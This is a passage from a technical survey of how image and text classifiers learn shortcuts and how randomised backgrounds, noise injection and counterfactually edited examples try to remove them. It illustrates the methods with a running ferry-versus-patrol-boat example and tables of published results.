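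*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* reports that a network can do worse on one group than another if that group is harder for it to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut. For example, a classifier could still be least accurate on patrol boats half hidden by spray, even if the archive had equal numbers of images from each group.

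## Noise and randomised backgrounds, 2017 to 2026

An engineer who cannot photograph more ferries in storms can alter existing photographs. Researchers use the term "noise injection" for three kinds of alteration. Whole-image noise adds a small random amount to every pixel. Sea-only noise disturbs the water but not the ship, for example by changing the water's brightness at random. Random replacement replaces the sea with another, chosen without regard to the type of ship.

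| Alteration | Predictivity of the water | Availability of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | Hardly changes | Falls, but often less than the hull's |
| Sea-only noise | Falls only if the noise can make calm water pass for rough | Falls |
| Random replacement | Falls toward chance as the engineer alters more images | Stays about the same |

### Noise over the whole image

Independent noise averages out over a large area. If rough water covers 5,000 pixels and a mast covers 50, the noise in the water's average brightness is ten times smaller than the noise in the mast's. Noise strong enough to hide the mast can therefore leave the state of the sea visible.

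Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data*, showed that input noise in effect blurs the function a network is trying to fit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, then worked out what small noise does to the training error. He wrote the network's output on a noisy input as its output on the clean input, plus terms in the noise and its square. The noise averages zero, so the terms in the noise itself vanish, but its square averages η², the variance of the noise. For squared error and a single output y, this leaves

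error with noise ≈ error without noise + (η²/2) × average of Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i)².

Another term, involving the curvature of the output, vanishes at the minimum. The remaining sum is large when a small change to an input value x_i changes the output a lot, so adding small noise penalises steep responses. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy.

This penalty applies equally to every pixel, whether it belongs to the hull or the water. In a linear classifier, the slopes are the weights, and a cue of size 3 needs a third of the weight of a cue of size 1 to have the same effect on the output. Its penalty is therefore a ninth as large, so adding noise pushes the classifier towards the larger cue.

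Suppose again that in the fleet example, the hull cue has size 1 and is right 90% of the time, while the water cue has size 3 and is right 85% of the time. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, we can solve for the final weights exactly. The table shows how much each cue adds to the output when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Alteration | Hull | Water | Cue the classifier follows when they disagree |
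|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.37 | Hull |
| Noise on both cues | 0.26 | 0.50 | Water |
| The same noise on the water only | 0.62 | 0.32 | Hull |
| Water replaced at random in every image | 0.80 | 0 | Hull |

Adding noise to both cues creates a shortcut that ordinary training would have avoided. The classifier switches from relying on the hull to relying on the water once the standard deviation of the noise passes about 0.5. Noise may still help by blurring the details that let a network memorise the exceptions, but an engineer cannot count on it to remove a shortcut.

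### Noise on the shortcut only

Li and colleagues randomised the brightness of the clutter in radar images by multiplying all the clutter in each image by one random factor. They chose the factor so that the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness fell within the same 3-decibel range for every class. Scaling all the clutter equally preserved its pattern of bright and dark points, so the larger networks could still use the texture of the grass. An engineer randomising the sea in the fleet archive would have to vary its colour, wave height and texture as well as its brightness.

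The method also needs an outline of the object. Li and colleagues used outlines that other researchers had computed from 3D models of the vehicles, and some of these did not match the radar images. An outline that is too large leaves some of the background without noise, and one that is too small adds noise to part of the vehicle.

### Replacing the sea in some of the images

Suppose the engineer replaces the sea in a fraction p of the fleet photographs and tosses a coin to choose calm or rough water. The water is then right 95% of the time in the unaltered photographs and 50% of the time in the altered ones, so its predictivity is

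0.95(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.95 − 0.45p.

| Fraction replaced | Predictivity of the water | Odds from the water alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 72.5% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 9/10 | 54.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

Once p exceeds one ninth, or about 111 photographs, the water is a worse predictor than the hull. A network may still rely on the water because it is easier to extract, so replacing the water in every photograph is safer.

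The calculation also assumes that the network can't distinguish altered photographs from unaltered ones. If it can, it could learn a separate rule for each kind, as it could with a mixture of real and simulated pictures. It would use the hull when it detects a pasted edge and the water when it doesn't. With half the seas replaced, this would be right 92.5% of the time in training, compared with 90% for the hull alone. The engineer can prevent this by cutting and pasting every ship, including those that keep the same kind of water.

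*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the general principle. Training encourages predictions that ignore an irrelevant property of an image if that property varies independently of both the relevant property and the label. Ship images do not fully meet this condition, because rough water also changes how the hull looks.

### Randomising a whole simulated scene

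In robotics, engineers often train networks on simulated images, where they can change anything. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on crude simulated images, without realistic surfaces, to locate a block on a table. Their method, called *domain randomisation*, randomly varied the colours and patterns of the objects, table, floor and robot in every image, along with the lights, the camera's position and up to ten other objects on the table. They hoped that with enough variation, the network would treat a real photograph as one more random scene.

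On 480 real webcam pictures, the networks' average error was around 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the best networks picked up the right block in 38 of 40 attempts, even when other blocks of the same colour were nearby. Because colours were random in training, the networks had to rely on shape and size.

Tobin and colleagues then left out parts of the method to find which ones mattered.

| Training | Error, block alone | Error with other objects on the table |
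|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| Without pixel noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Without varying the camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Without other objects in training | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm |

Pixel noise barely affected the result, but leaving other objects out of the training scenes quadrupled the error on cluttered tables. Tests using only tables with a single block would not have revealed this problem. Variety within each property also mattered, since accuracy fell considerably when the training scenes used fewer than 1,000 random textures.

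The experiment measured how well training transfers from simulation to reality, and did not include a planted shortcut. It still shows that randomising some properties does not protect against those left fixed. For example, Tobin and colleagues kept the table at the same height, so their results do not show whether the network would work on a higher table.

The random range also has to include the real conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that this is why engineers usually calibrate the simulator to the real system first. Tobin and colleagues did not use realistic textures or lighting, but they placed the simulated camera by hand near the real camera's position before varying it. If simulated waves never exceed one metre, the training images won't show a ferry in a storm, however much the waves vary below that height.

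### Repainting photographs in random styles

Texture can also be a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture came from different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

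To make texture uninformative, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. This mostly kept objects' outlines but replaced their surfaces. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

They checked that the repainting had removed the texture cue by training networks that could only use small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, such a network had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of repainted ones.

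| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% |
| Repainted only | 60.2% |
| Ordinary and repainted | 74.6% |
| Ordinary and repainted, then ordinary only | 76.7% |

Training only on repainted pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 16 points. Some loss is expected, because texture is often useful evidence and the network had never trained on a normal photograph. Mixing in ordinary pictures recovered most of the accuracy, and a final round of training on ordinary pictures recovered the rest. Accuracy on ordinary pictures does not measure how much of the preference for shape survived that final round.

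The network trained on repainted pictures was also more accurate under almost every distortion tested, although it had not trained on any of them. The exception was blur, possibly because the network had learned from the paintings to rely on sharp edges.

Repainting changes the ship and the sea in the same way, without changing the layout of the scene. It might hide the fine texture of rough water, but large waves would remain and would still predict "patrol boat". When texture is the core feature, as in the tissue and fabric pictures that Şirin and colleagues studied, repainting would destroy what the classifier is supposed to learn.

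### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues tested random background replacement. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 5,045 training pictures in each. They used a program to cut out the objects, then pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The new background came from the same class as the object, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order.

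| Test pictures | Network trained on ordinary pictures | Network trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background from the next class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The network trained on random backgrounds classified about 71% of pasted objects correctly, whatever the background. On backgrounds alone, it did only slightly better than the 11% expected from guessing. The method therefore removed nearly all reliance on the background, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by almost 13 points.

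Most of that loss seems to come from the cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, so the background was still a useful cue. It scored 75.0% on unaltered pictures, only 2 points more than the network trained on random backgrounds. Both networks had learned from objects with rough edges and traces of their old surroundings. The researchers removed bad cut-outs by hand from the test pictures but not from the training pictures.

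Replacement backgrounds have to be chosen at random, because swapping them by a fixed rule creates a new shortcut. A network trained on images whose backgrounds all came from the next class scored 78.1% on similar images, but 48.5% when the background came from the object's own class. It had learned to associate each background with the class before it. An engineer who moved every ferry into a storm and every patrol boat into calm water would create the same problem.

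A background can reveal an object's class even after the object has been removed. Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle where the object had been with copies of the surrounding scenery, but the rectangle's size sometimes remained visible, and size is related to class. They avoided using a generative model because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) also warns that generated backgrounds can include unwanted objects. For example, a model filling the gap left by a ferry might add another ship.

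Training on more ordinary pictures improved object recognition but did not remove the reliance on backgrounds. A network trained on about four times as many ordinary pictures reached 75.6% accuracy on random backgrounds and 96.3% on unaltered pictures, beating the network trained on random backgrounds in both tests. But its accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points when backgrounds from the object's own class were replaced with backgrounds from random classes.

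### Background swapping since 2025

Later methods try to avoid the damage from pasting. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies background swapping to all of ImageNet. It cuts out each object, fills the gap with plausible scenery, and pastes the object onto another background at a random position and varied size. It slightly blurs the object's edges and can mix in unaltered pictures.

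| Network and usual training | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, basic alterations | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT-S, strong alterations | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| ViT-L, strong alterations | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 78.8% |

These are accuracies on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, medium and large vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The gain ranged from nothing to 6 points, depending on the network and on which other alterations the researchers used, such as crops, colour changes and blends of pictures. Pasting therefore need not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Since ForAug also varies position and size, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the backgrounds.

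ForAug may work less well where a shortcut is already strong. It makes several cut-outs of each object and favours those where six existing classifiers recognise the class in the cut-out but not in the remaining background. If those classifiers recognised ships by the water, ForAug might favour a cut-out that included a strip of sea with the hull.

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used the Waterbirds benchmark to test whether swapping works when every training picture shows the bird against its usual background. People marked which patches of 287 pictures contained the bird, and a network learned from these to find the birds in the rest. Another network filled the gaps left by removing the birds, and the method then combined birds and backgrounds at random.

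| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with exceptions in training | Worst-group accuracy without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Blended pictures and colour changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Earlier swapping method with full outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Roder and Schweighofer's method | over 92% | about 92% |

Blending pictures and changing their colours alters the whole image without separating the bird from its background. When the training set had no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, this gave less than half the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. Swapping backgrounds worked about equally well with and without such exceptions, which makes it attractive for combinations that nobody can photograph. The quality of the filling hardly mattered, and even scrambled pixels gave good results.

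However, Waterbirds itself consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so its test pictures, unlike real photographs, have the same kind of artificial edges as its training pictures. The result is therefore strong evidence that swapping backgrounds breaks the link between bird and scenery, but weaker evidence that the network will then do well on real photographs.

Researchers are still trying different ways to hide the traces of cutting and pasting objects. *Bg-Mix* (2026), a method for electron microscope images, can blur the pasted edges or leave them sharp. It can also enlarge the largest object-free square of an image into a complete background. This avoids having to fill the gap left by a removed object, but in a ship photograph it would also enlarge the waves.

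Some researchers prefer to correct the network rather than the images. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran networks on pairs of pictures, one with a cue, such as a background, and one without. One layer at a time, they replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. In early layers this undid most of the cue's effect, but in later layers it undid little, because the effect had spread to other locations. A correction in a later layer may therefore miss a shortcut that replacing the background in the training images would have prevented.

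### Why the sea is hard to replace

A ship is harder to cut out cleanly than a bird on a branch because the ship and the water around it affect each other. The wake starts at the hull, and its shape depends on the ship's speed. Spray covers part of the hull and is partly transparent, so a cut-out of the bow includes some of the original sea. Calm water reflects the ship, while high waves hide the bottom of the hull and tilt the ship.

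If the cut-out includes the wake and spray, it brings the shortcut into the new picture. If it leaves them out, the new picture shows a fast ship with no wake, or a ship in a storm with a dry deck and a level hull. The label is still correct, but the hull's tilt still indicates the original weather.

Suppose that tilt alone reveals the original state of the sea 80% of the time, equally often for both types of ship. After the engineer replaces every sea at random, tilt still predicts the type of ship with 77% accuracy (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). Spray, hidden parts of the hull and the light on the deck may each add more information. If together they always reveal the original state of the sea, they predict the type of ship with 95% accuracy, as the water did at the start.

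The engineer can weaken these remaining cues by randomising them too. Rotating every cut-out by a random angle makes tilt less informative, and adding artificial spray to both kinds of ship does the same for spray. Roder and Schweighofer resized, moved and rotated their birds before pasting them, which improved their results.

A simulator offers a more complete solution, because the engineer can randomise the weather. If the sea state is chosen independently of ship type, and the waves, wake, spray and tilt are then calculated from it, the weather cannot create a link between these features and the class. A small patrol boat may still roll more than a large ferry in the same waves, but that difference is due to the ship. Simulated pictures will differ from real photographs, so the engineer also needs to test the network on real ones.

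### Testing on unaltered photographs

A test on altered pictures can make randomisation look better than it is. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by 18 points on random backgrounds and lowered it by 13 on unaltered pictures. Relying on the shortcut can raise average accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the engineer needs a separate score for each group.

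The fleet archive has only 50 exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer's result suggests that background swapping can work without any exceptions in training, so the engineer could keep all 50 for testing. Even then, if the classifier were right on 90% of them, the uncertainty would be about 8 percentage points either way, so it would be worth taking more photographs for the test.

The engineer can separate the effect of random seas from that of pasting by training three networks: one on unaltered photographs, one on ships pasted onto the same kind of water, and one on ships pasted onto random water. If random water improves performance on the unaltered exceptions but same-kind water does not, the randomisation has reduced the reliance on the sea. If both pasted versions do worse than ordinary training on the usual photographs, the cut-outs probably need more work. If random water doesn't change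 performance on the exceptions, the network may still be using the wake, the spray or the tilt.

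## Counterfactual examples, 2019 to 2026

If an engineer replaces the sea in a photograph of a ship and keeps the original, the dataset contains two images with one known difference. Counterfactual examples like this can test a trained classifier, and since 2019 researchers have also used them as training data. They tried the method widely on text before images, and the results on text were mixed.

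### Two kinds of pair

A *sea-switched pair* shows the same ferry in calm water and in rough water, with both pictures labelled "ferry". It penalises a network whose answer changes with the water. A *ship-switched pair* shows a ferry and a patrol boat in the same water, each with its own label, and penalises a network that gives the same answer for both. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the first effect as preventing over-sensitivity and the second as reducing under-sensitivity.

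Both kinds weaken the link between water and label by the same amount. Suppose the engineer picks a fraction f of the fleet photographs at random and adds one altered copy of each. The water gives the right label in 95% of the originals. Switching either the sea or the ship makes the water wrong where it was right and right where it was wrong, so it gives the right label in 5% of the copies. Its predictivity in the enlarged archive is

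(0.95 + 0.05f) / (1 + f).

| Fraction copied | Copies added | Predictivity of the water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.059 | 59 | just under 90% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 65% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |

About 59 copies bring the water below the hull's 90%, nearly the same as the 56 new photographs of exceptions that would do so.

The two kinds of pair have different effects on the rest of the picture. The next table assumes a copy of every photograph.

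| Property that predicts the label in the archive | After sea-switching | After ship-switching |
|---|---|---|
| State of the water | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |
| Camera, light or quay | Still predicts the label | Falls to chance |
| A part of the ship that the editor leaves alone | Still predicts the label | Falls to chance |

Changing the sea in an image while keeping the ship removes only the shortcut that the engineer has thought of. Changing the ship while keeping the rest of the image stops every unedited shortcut from predicting the label, including ones nobody has noticed. But if the editor turns a ferry into a patrol boat only by painting a coastguard stripe on it, the shape of the hull also stops predicting the label, and training can teach the network to ignore it.

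Counterfactual pairs also change how much a classifier relies on memorised details. In the earlier maximum-margin example, where the hull is always legible, 0.55 of the classifier's score came from the water and 0.36 from the hull. When every photograph is paired with a copy in which the sea is switched, none of the score comes from the water, 0.71 comes from the hull and 0.29 comes from details such as clouds and gulls. Those details still help because both pictures in a pair share them and have the same label. When the ship is switched instead, the same clouds and gulls appear under both labels, so memorising them doesn't help and the whole score comes from the hull.

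### Clues that crowd workers left behind

Much of the work on text concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, which it must label as entailment (definitely true), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (possibly true). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a standard dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label.

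*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, the text equivalent of a background-only control. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, yet the classifier chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%.

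The clues were *annotation artefacts*, traces of the habits that workers adopted to write quickly. Words such as "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were signs of contradiction. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" was a sign probably because many premises described dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Both words appear in the example in SNLI's instructions, so the instructions may have caused part of the problem.

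Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the others. Deleting the easy examples from the training set might not help. If an engineer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with that word are all entailed or neutral, so the word becomes a new clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead.

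Later models may depend less on the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI's development set and found that three pretrained models, including BERT, scored between 35% and 36%, the same as always choosing the most common label. An older type of model still scored 45%. This evidence is limited because examples without premises are also unfamiliar inputs, so a model could fail on them and still rely on a telltale word when the premise is present.

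### A test where shared words mislead

Another shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time where it applies. It fails for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

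McCoy and colleagues built a shifted test called HANS from sentence templates. The shared-words rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 examples and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers found the test fairly hard but were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty does not explain the models' one-sided errors.

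The researchers then added 30,000 new examples made from the same templates to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%. Most models then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stayed about the same, while two older models lost 3 and 6 points.

To check whether the models had merely memorised the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the added examples. BERT handled some of the missing kinds of sentence well. But when the only passive premises in the added examples were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT misclassified every passive premise in the test that did. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailment". Similarly, if an engineer adds foggy photographs of patrol boats but none of ferries, the classifier may learn that fog means "patrol boat".

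### Asking people to rewrite the examples

HANS targets a shortcut that its creators already suspected. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted a method that would also work on shortcuts nobody had listed. They had crowd workers create the textual version of ship-switched pairs by turning negative film reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, with as few changes as possible. A worker might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars" and "worst" to "wildest", but leave the plot and the genre alone.

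The original reviews contained shortcuts such as "romantic", which predicted a positive review, and "horror", which predicted a negative one. Because the editors rarely changed these words, each appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, and they stopped predicting the label.

The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that here uses word frequencies.

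| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, edited tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Replacing half of the original training reviews with edited versions lowered each classifier's score on original reviews by less than 2 points and raised its score on edited ones by 9 to 33 points. Some of that gain may come from learning how the editors write, since they often inserted plain words such as "great" and "bad". An SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but 58.3% on originals.

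Reviews from other sources are a fairer test because no editor had rewritten them. Training with edited reviews, rather than the same number of original ones, also raised BERT's accuracy on these sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Four other types of classifier improved in nearly every case.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit examples from SNLI. For each original, workers changed the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. *PairCFR* (2024), a later study that uses the dataset, reports 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears under all three labels, so it gives no clue to the answer. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on original examples after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0%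 after training on 8,300 examples that mixed originals and edits.

### Contrast sets

Edited examples can also be used purely for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small changes to test examples from ten existing datasets, usually in ways that altered the correct answer. The variants of one original example form a *contrast set*. Models scored up to 25% lower on the variants than on the original tests, even though the researchers had not chosen the changes to fool any particular model.

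The researchers also measured *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. In the fleet, the sea rule gives both pictures in a ship-switched pair the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Random guessing would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency would be 25%, so consistency can distinguish a classifier that relies on the shortcut from one that guesses. The hull rule has an accuracy of 90% and, if its errors on the two pictures are independent, a consistency of 81%.

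For many of the datasets, producing 1,000 good variants took one person about a week, far less work than building a training set. The researchers kept the variants out of training so that models could not learn the patterns of the edits. A poor score proves that a model fails near the chosen examples. A model that scores well may still have shortcuts, because nobody can write every possible variant.

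### Should any single word predict the answer?

Balancing a dataset requires deciding which correlations to remove. For language understanding, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* for removing all the simple ones. The word "amazing" appears more often in positive reviews, but a sarcastic reviewer can use it in a negative one, so someone who understands the language works out the meaning from how the words combine. The researchers therefore want a dataset in which each word, taken alone, appears equally often with every label.

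They also show why people rarely produce such a dataset. Suppose as many ferries as patrol boats sail in rough water, but the photographer skips each of those ferries with probability r. For every patrol boat in rough water, the archive then gets 1 − r ferries, so the share of patrol boats among its rough-water photographs is

1 / (2 − r).

The share is 50% if r is zero and 95% if the photographer skips about 95% of the ferries, as in the fleet archive. Taking more photographs in the same way makes the link more statistically certain but does not change the share.

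To detect such links, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test. If a feature appears in n examples and a share p of them have one of two equally common labels, then

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

For rough water in the fleet archive, z is about 20, far more than chance would produce. If 52% of the photographs with a feature share one of two labels, z is only 0.9 for 500 such photographs but 4 for 10,000, so small imbalances become detectable as a dataset grows. In SNLI, the test flagged many common words with only a slight imbalance, including "to" and "for" in neutral sentences and "near" in entailed ones.

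These weak clues still affected models. The researchers tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it single words instead of full examples. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly linked words did. On a smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2 points.

The argument depends on the classifier's purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately. The argument also fits ships less well than sentences, because a single part of a ship, such as a car ramp at the bow, can be good evidence of its type. The test could still help someone building a ship classifier if they required the water, the camera and the season to be uninformative, but not the parts of the ship.

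### When edited examples did not help

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the edited inference examples prepare a model for new kinds of text. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets: 1,700 originals, the same originals with their edits (8,300 examples in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested each resulting model on MultiNLI.

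Adding edited examples to the originals improved the model, but it did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. Comparing it only with a model trained on the originals would have hidden this, because adding the edits also makes the training set nearly five times as large. Editing an example seems to take workers about as long as writing a new one, so the researchers saw no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

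On one test, the model trained with edits did worse than both the model trained on ordinary examples and the one trained on just the 1,700 originals. Researchers had added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the test, which introduces a negation without changing the hypothesis's truth. Huang and colleagues suspected that the editors had often used negation to make a contradiction, which would have strengthened an existing shortcut.

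The edits also made the training text less varied. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. An edited review or ship photograph also repeats most of its original, so it adds less new material than a fresh example.

Joshi and He found further causes. They first analysed a linear model with two core features and a shortcut. If the edits change both core features along with the label, the model ignores the shortcut, which the edits leave unchanged. If they change only one core feature, the model ignores the other as well as the shortcut, because neither changes with the label. When the edited feature carries too little of the information, as with the coastguard stripe, the model can do worse than one trained without edits.

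They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 700 originals and 700 edits. The columns show accuracy on edits of each type.

| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Originals and replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Originals and inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

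Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others. Training on insertions instead of ordinary examples lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. On a question-answering dataset, however, training on edits that replaced words also improved accuracy on every other type of edit.

Joshi and He confirmed the suspicion about negation. Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI examples with a negation in the hypothesis, and the edits increased its share. Training on the edits reduced accuracy on the "and false is not true" test from 57.5% to 49.6%. The edited set also had a stronger link between shared words and entailment, the shortcut that HANS tests.

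### What could make the edits work

The positive and negative results come partly from different tasks. Kaushik and colleagues found gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp after training on edited film reviews. An editor can reverse a review's opinion in many ways, and workers had to change a whole paragraph. The failures came mostly from natural language inference, where sentences are short and inserting one "not" can be enough to change the label. Kaushik and colleagues had not tested their inference models on text from other sources, so Huang and colleagues' result does not contradict their measurements.

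Counterfactual examples seem to help more when they include more types of edit. When Joshi and He added edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose with each addition. Simply collecting more edits worked less well, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary SNLI data did better, apparently because the workers writing the edits kept making the same kinds of change.

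The effect of counterfactual edits also depends on the model. On MultiNLI, they made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary examples) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT and may already have been able to learn from the few useful exceptions in ordinary data.

There is also evidence that editors do find core features. Joshi and He report that *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a follow-up by Kaushik and others, found that adding noise to the words editors had changed reduced accuracy more than adding it elsewhere in the text. This is consistent with the failures, because the edited words may not be the only important ones.

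Researchers have tried to improve both the edits and the training. Joshi and He suggest having a language model fill in different blanks in each sentence and then asking people to label the results, which would stop workers from making the same kind of edit repeatedly. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. *PairCFR* uses contrastive learning, which compares examples with each other as well as with their labels. This at least uses the pairing between examples, which ordinary training discards.

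Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, raise the broader objection that refining a dataset removes only the biases that people have recognised. The objection applies fully to sea-switched pairs and to the examples added after HANS. Edits that change the label can also remove shortcuts nobody recognised, but the editors' habits can introduce new ones.

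### Generating pairs of images

Editing a photograph convincingly by hand takes much longer than the few minutes needed to rewrite a sentence, so researchers use generative models. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents a fast way to do this. A pretrained network first turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The system then finds directions in embedding space that correspond to separate properties, such as the brightness of the background, so that moving the embedding along one direction should change one property. A diffusion model, which builds pictures by removing noise step by step, turns the new embedding back into a picture. It also receives a second code that preserves most of the original details.

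To find out what a classifier relies on, the system moves the embedding just far enough to reverse the classifier's answer. If z is the embedding, w·z is the classifier's score and v is the chosen direction, it adds

−2 (w·z) / (w·v) × v.

Suppose the score is 3 and one step along v raises it by 0.5. The formula gives 12 steps in the opposite direction, which changes the score to −3.

A person or a program, called the teacher, then checks whether the core feature has changed. In the fleet example, the system might roughen the water around a ferry until the classifier labels the ship "patrol boat". The teacher would confirm that the ship is still a ferry, and the method would add the picture to the training set with its old label, forming a sea-switched pair. If the ship itself had changed, the method would discard the picture. The method therefore uses only label-keeping pairs and concentrates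 on changes that affect the classifier.

Bender and Morik tested the method on two datasets in which the shortcut matched the label in 98% of training pictures. In the artificial one, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. The other used celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the class and gender as the shortcut. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups for a network trained from scratch.

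| Method | Square | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 74.3% |
| Better of two methods that use group labels | 61.3% | 77.5% |
| Better of two methods that penalise use of the shortcut | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 91.9% | 78.3% |

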